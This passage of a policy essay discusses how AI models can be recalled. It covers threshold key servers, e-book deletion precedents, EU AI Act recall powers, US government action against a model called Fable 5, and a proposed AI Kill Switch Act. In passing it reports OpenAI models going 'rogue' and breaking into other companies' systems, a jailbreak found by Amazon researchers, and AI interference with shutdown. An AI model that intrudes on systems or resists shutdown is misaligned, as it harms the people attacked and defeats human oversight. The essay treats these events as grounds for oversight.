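If $k$ of $n$ servers must cooperate to unlock a key, then $n-k+1$ of them must refuse in order to stop the model. With three servers, the developer has three choices:

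| Servers needed to unlock | Servers that must refuse to stop the model | One server fails | Someone forces one server to refuse | One server ignores a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Model runs | Model runs | Recall fails |
| 2 | 2 | Model runs | Model runs | Recall works |
| 3 | 1 | Model stops | Model stops | Recall works |

Requiring two out of three is the only choice that copes with one bad server in all three cases. It also makes outages rarer. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are down at once is

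$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

While one server is down, however, either of the other two can stop the model alone.

Three key servers may fail independently and still be subject to the same government. Commerce Secretary Lutnick addressed his June order to Anthropic, which would have applied it to all three servers if it had owned them. Resisting pressure from one government requires servers with different operators in different countries. But a justified order then also needs the agreement of an operator abroad, who may have to be reached in the middle of the night.

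Because a locked key can be unlocked again, the operators could agree to lock it for one day at any single operator's request and require two operators for anything longer. An emergency stop would then be quick, and a mistaken or coerced one would last only a day. This arrangement doesn't protect users of a hosted model, because the developer or its cloud partner runs all the servers. Those users depend on the developer's own rules about who may order a shutdown.

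### What booksellers did with the power

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles. The company that had listed these editions in Amazon's shop did not have the rights to sell them. Amazon refunded customers but had not warned them. A student who was reading *1984* for school could no longer make sense of his notes, which referred to passages in the deleted book. He sued, and Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised.

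Amazon had a reasonable ground for acting, but readers still felt that someone had entered their homes and taken a book off the shelf. In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books remotely from Kindles in the United States without the owner's consent, with a few exceptions. These included books that had not been paid for, orders from a court or regulator, and harmful code. An AI developer could likewise keep the power to recall a model but list the permitted grounds in its contracts before it needs to use that power.

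Customers sometimes lose access even though nobody wanted to take the product away. Microsoft closed its e-book shop in 2019, and the books stopped opening that July because they depended on its servers. Microsoft refunded customers and paid an extra $25 to those who had made notes. It had been less generous in 2008, when it announced that it would stop issuing keys for songs from its closed MSN Music shop. The songs would still play on computers that already had the keys, but customers would not be able to move them to a new computer. After complaints, Microsoft agreed to keep the key servers running until at least the end of 2011.

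Encrypted local models carry the same risk. If the developer goes bankrupt or drops the product, and the model fails closed, every customer's copy stops within one lease. The developer could give customers a permanent key before shutting down, but then nobody could recall the model. With three independent operators, two could keep issuing keys after the developer was gone, and could still withhold them if the model later proved dangerous. Somebody would have to pay the operators to keep running.

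### Who can order a recall now

The developer of a hosted model can usually recall it without asking anyone, because its terms of service let it suspend or discontinue what it offers. The developer doesn't need a safety reason, and may retire a model because few people use it or to free hardware for a newer one.

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate". The request is close to an order in practice, because a provider that ignores it, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

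Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to a recall, which is more drastic. It also sets no deadline and has no emergency procedure. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may talk to the provider first, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect the provider well, but they suit a dispute that lasts months better than a recall needed within hours.

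National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, the products built on models. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. It must tell the Commission and the other member states about the measure, which counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

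This power has also applied since August, but an authority can use it only against a system that breaks a rule already in force. The July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by the EU's existing product laws. Until those duties apply, a national authority that finds a badly tested recruitment system may be unable to use them as grounds for a recall under the Act.

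The same amendment put the AI Office in sole charge of systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that the Office is responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and that there are exceptions for some regulated products and high-risk uses. The AI Office is therefore usually responsible for an ordinary chatbot from the company that trained its model. A national authority would normally be responsible for a customer-service chatbot that another company built on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and could recall the chatbot but not the model.

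The United States has no law written for recalling AI models. Against Anthropic, Lutnick used export controls, which formally restricted only foreigners' access. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for the government to test advanced models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government created a licensing system anyway. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The article treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind later requests.

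The programme's rules are still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare on October 13, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. A developer can't tell what would lead this government to block or recall its model, and a customer can't tell how likely a block or recall is.

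### The case for a public power

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its model has to weigh the danger to others against its own lost income, and its competitors gain if it switches the model off. A government has no sales to lose and may have information from its intelligence agencies that the developer lacks. It can also impose the same standard on every developer, so that cautious developers don't lose customers to less cautious ones.

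A week before Fable 5 was withdrawn, Olaizola Rosenblat wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the executive order had created the scaffolding for a workable system but had failed to make it mandatory. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, proposed a mandatory system. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

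The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering an AI system as a service, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. Each company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off particular users and shut it down completely. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the weights, which would keep the recall reversible, and tell users about the order as far as practicable. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

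The bill's definition of a covered incident includes interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe many small failures. But the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", so the emergency power does not clearly apply if someone discovers a reliable way to get instructions for a weapon out of a model and nobody has yet used it. It also does not clearly apply to a jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. The bill would therefore give the government a legal procedure for some recalls without clearly covering the case where a recall could prevent the most harm.

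### The case against an unexplained order

The June 12 order did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This made it harder to correct the fault or to dispute that there was one. Other developers could not learn from the order what to fix in their own models. If those models had the same weakness, as Anthropic's tests suggested, leaving them out of the recall made it less useful and less fair.

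Secrecy also makes it hard to know why a government acted. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when the order came, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration wanted to hurt the company more than it feared the model, and called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Without the evidence, it is hard to check either that suspicion or the official reason. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that unpublished rules would let a president favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a model before an election.

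These objections come from more than one political camp. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also describes the programme as involuntary licensing in practice. Four days before the withdrawal, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* linked the executive order to a broader habit of relying on presidential discretion instead of ordinary procedures. The immediate problem for companies is uncertainty, which Axios' *AI+ Government* attributes to case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

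A government sometimes has good reason not to publish its evidence, since a detailed description of a jailbreak would help people use it. But it can still give the details to the developer, which needs them to fix the flaw, and to a judge, who can read them in private.

### Anthropic's position and what a law could add

Anthropic objected to the June order, but its statement that evening accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of frontier models.

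Anthropic also proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack, and is easy to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, among others. All of them sell AI services that a high score could interrupt, so a regulator should set its own thresholds even if it adopts their criteria.

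The AI Kill Switch Act has some of the protections that Anthropic and other critics wanted. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, along with the finding that prompted it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and no answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The system would stay off while the Secretary reconsiders, which makes sense in an emergency but means customers would lose service even if the order was a mistake. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would use the power, so the bill does not remove the worry about retaliation.

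The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict models to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override it. The bill puts no time limit on an order. Congress could make each order work like a lease, lapsing after, say, 14 days unless a court renewed it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under that rule the government would have had to justify them to a judge once. A court could keep renewing an order against a dangerous model for as long as the evidence supported doing so.

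### What a recall costs the people who depend on a model

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Most could switch to another model that evening with little trouble. Switching was harder for companies that had built the model into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised them to search their software for every direct or indirect use of Fable 5, including alternative names for the model and routes that would send requests to it automatically. Some companies may not have known they depended on it, because their systems switched to the newest model without anyone choosing it.

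Replacing a recalled model can take longer than locating it. A bank that has tested one model for checking loan documents has to find out whether another makes different mistakes, and whether the bank's rules on customer data allow the change. Greenberg Traurig lists such checks among the considerations before moving any work to another model. The bank can skip the checks and accept the risk, or stop the work until they are done.

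When a model is withdrawn, some users lose a companion as well as a tool. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, while others relied on it for company or emotional support and described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. When it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still a large number of people, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and users protested again.

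The warmth that people missed was close to the flattery that had led OpenAI to roll back an update of the same model in April 2025. Their distress was real, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have kept the model, because people can be attached to a model that is bad for them. The protests do show how hard it can be to keep a recalled model out of use. OpenAI gave in to protests over a model it had replaced for ordinary product reasons. A developer with weak or secret evidence of danger would face the same pressure and could say little in reply.

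### Doing less than a full recall

In 2023 O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommended that developers prepare a range of responses before anything went wrong. Developers should keep control over access to their models, set up teams with plans for responding to incidents, and make sure their customer agreements allow such responses. They should also agree on a common approach with regulators. A later bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses their term. It would have the Secretary consider requiring "a graduated deployment-corrections framework" that matches each measure to how severe and how immediate the risk is. The measures include slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

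The best measure depends on the fault. If a few accounts are misusing a model, the developer can close them. If one ability is dangerous, the developer can block it, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5, though this puts some of the burden on honest programmers. A full shutdown makes sense when the developer can't isolate the fault, or when the danger is too great to wait while it tries.

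A fallback model makes any of these less disruptive. Since July, Anthropic has told users when the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 and has had Opus 4.8 answer it instead. Automatic replacement suits a chatbot better than a system that recommends medicine doses, where a different model could make a new kind of mistake without anyone noticing. A hospital should test its fallback in advance and decide for itself when to use it. The fallback must also be free of the original fault. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so neither could have replaced the other, and an earlier version may have the same weakness as its successor. A second developer's model is safer in this respect but takes more work to maintain.

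Notice gives people time to make these changes. A developer recalling a hosted model only because it is old loses little by giving months of notice, since users can't download the weights in the meantime. With an encrypted local model, notice also gives a customer who wants to keep the model time to attack the hardware or disconnect the machine. A developer can safely give less notice the more dangerous the model is and the more of it the customer holds. It can still publish its general plan in advance, including the grounds for a recall and the fallback, without revealing when it will act.

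Exempting critical services from a recall can keep them running, but only for some kinds of danger. If strangers might misuse a model to attack computer systems, a power company that uses it to defend its network can reasonably keep it. The government accepted this when it let named institutions have Mythos 5 back first. If the model itself makes dangerous mistakes, exempting hospitals and power companies would leave it running where its mistakes do the most harm. These institutions need a tested replacement or a person who can take over the work. The developer has to choose the exempt customers and give each its own credentials before an emergency.

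Customers and the developer currently bear most of the cost of the disruption a recall causes. A government that orders a recall by mistake loses nothing directly. By contrast, when the US government orders a flock killed to stop bird flu, it compensates the farmer, partly so that farmers will report outbreaks instead of hiding them. Compensation for mistaken AI recalls could similarly make developers more willing to report faults and officials more careful about their evidence. Developers whose models were dangerous should not be compensated, because that would give developers less reason to test models before release.
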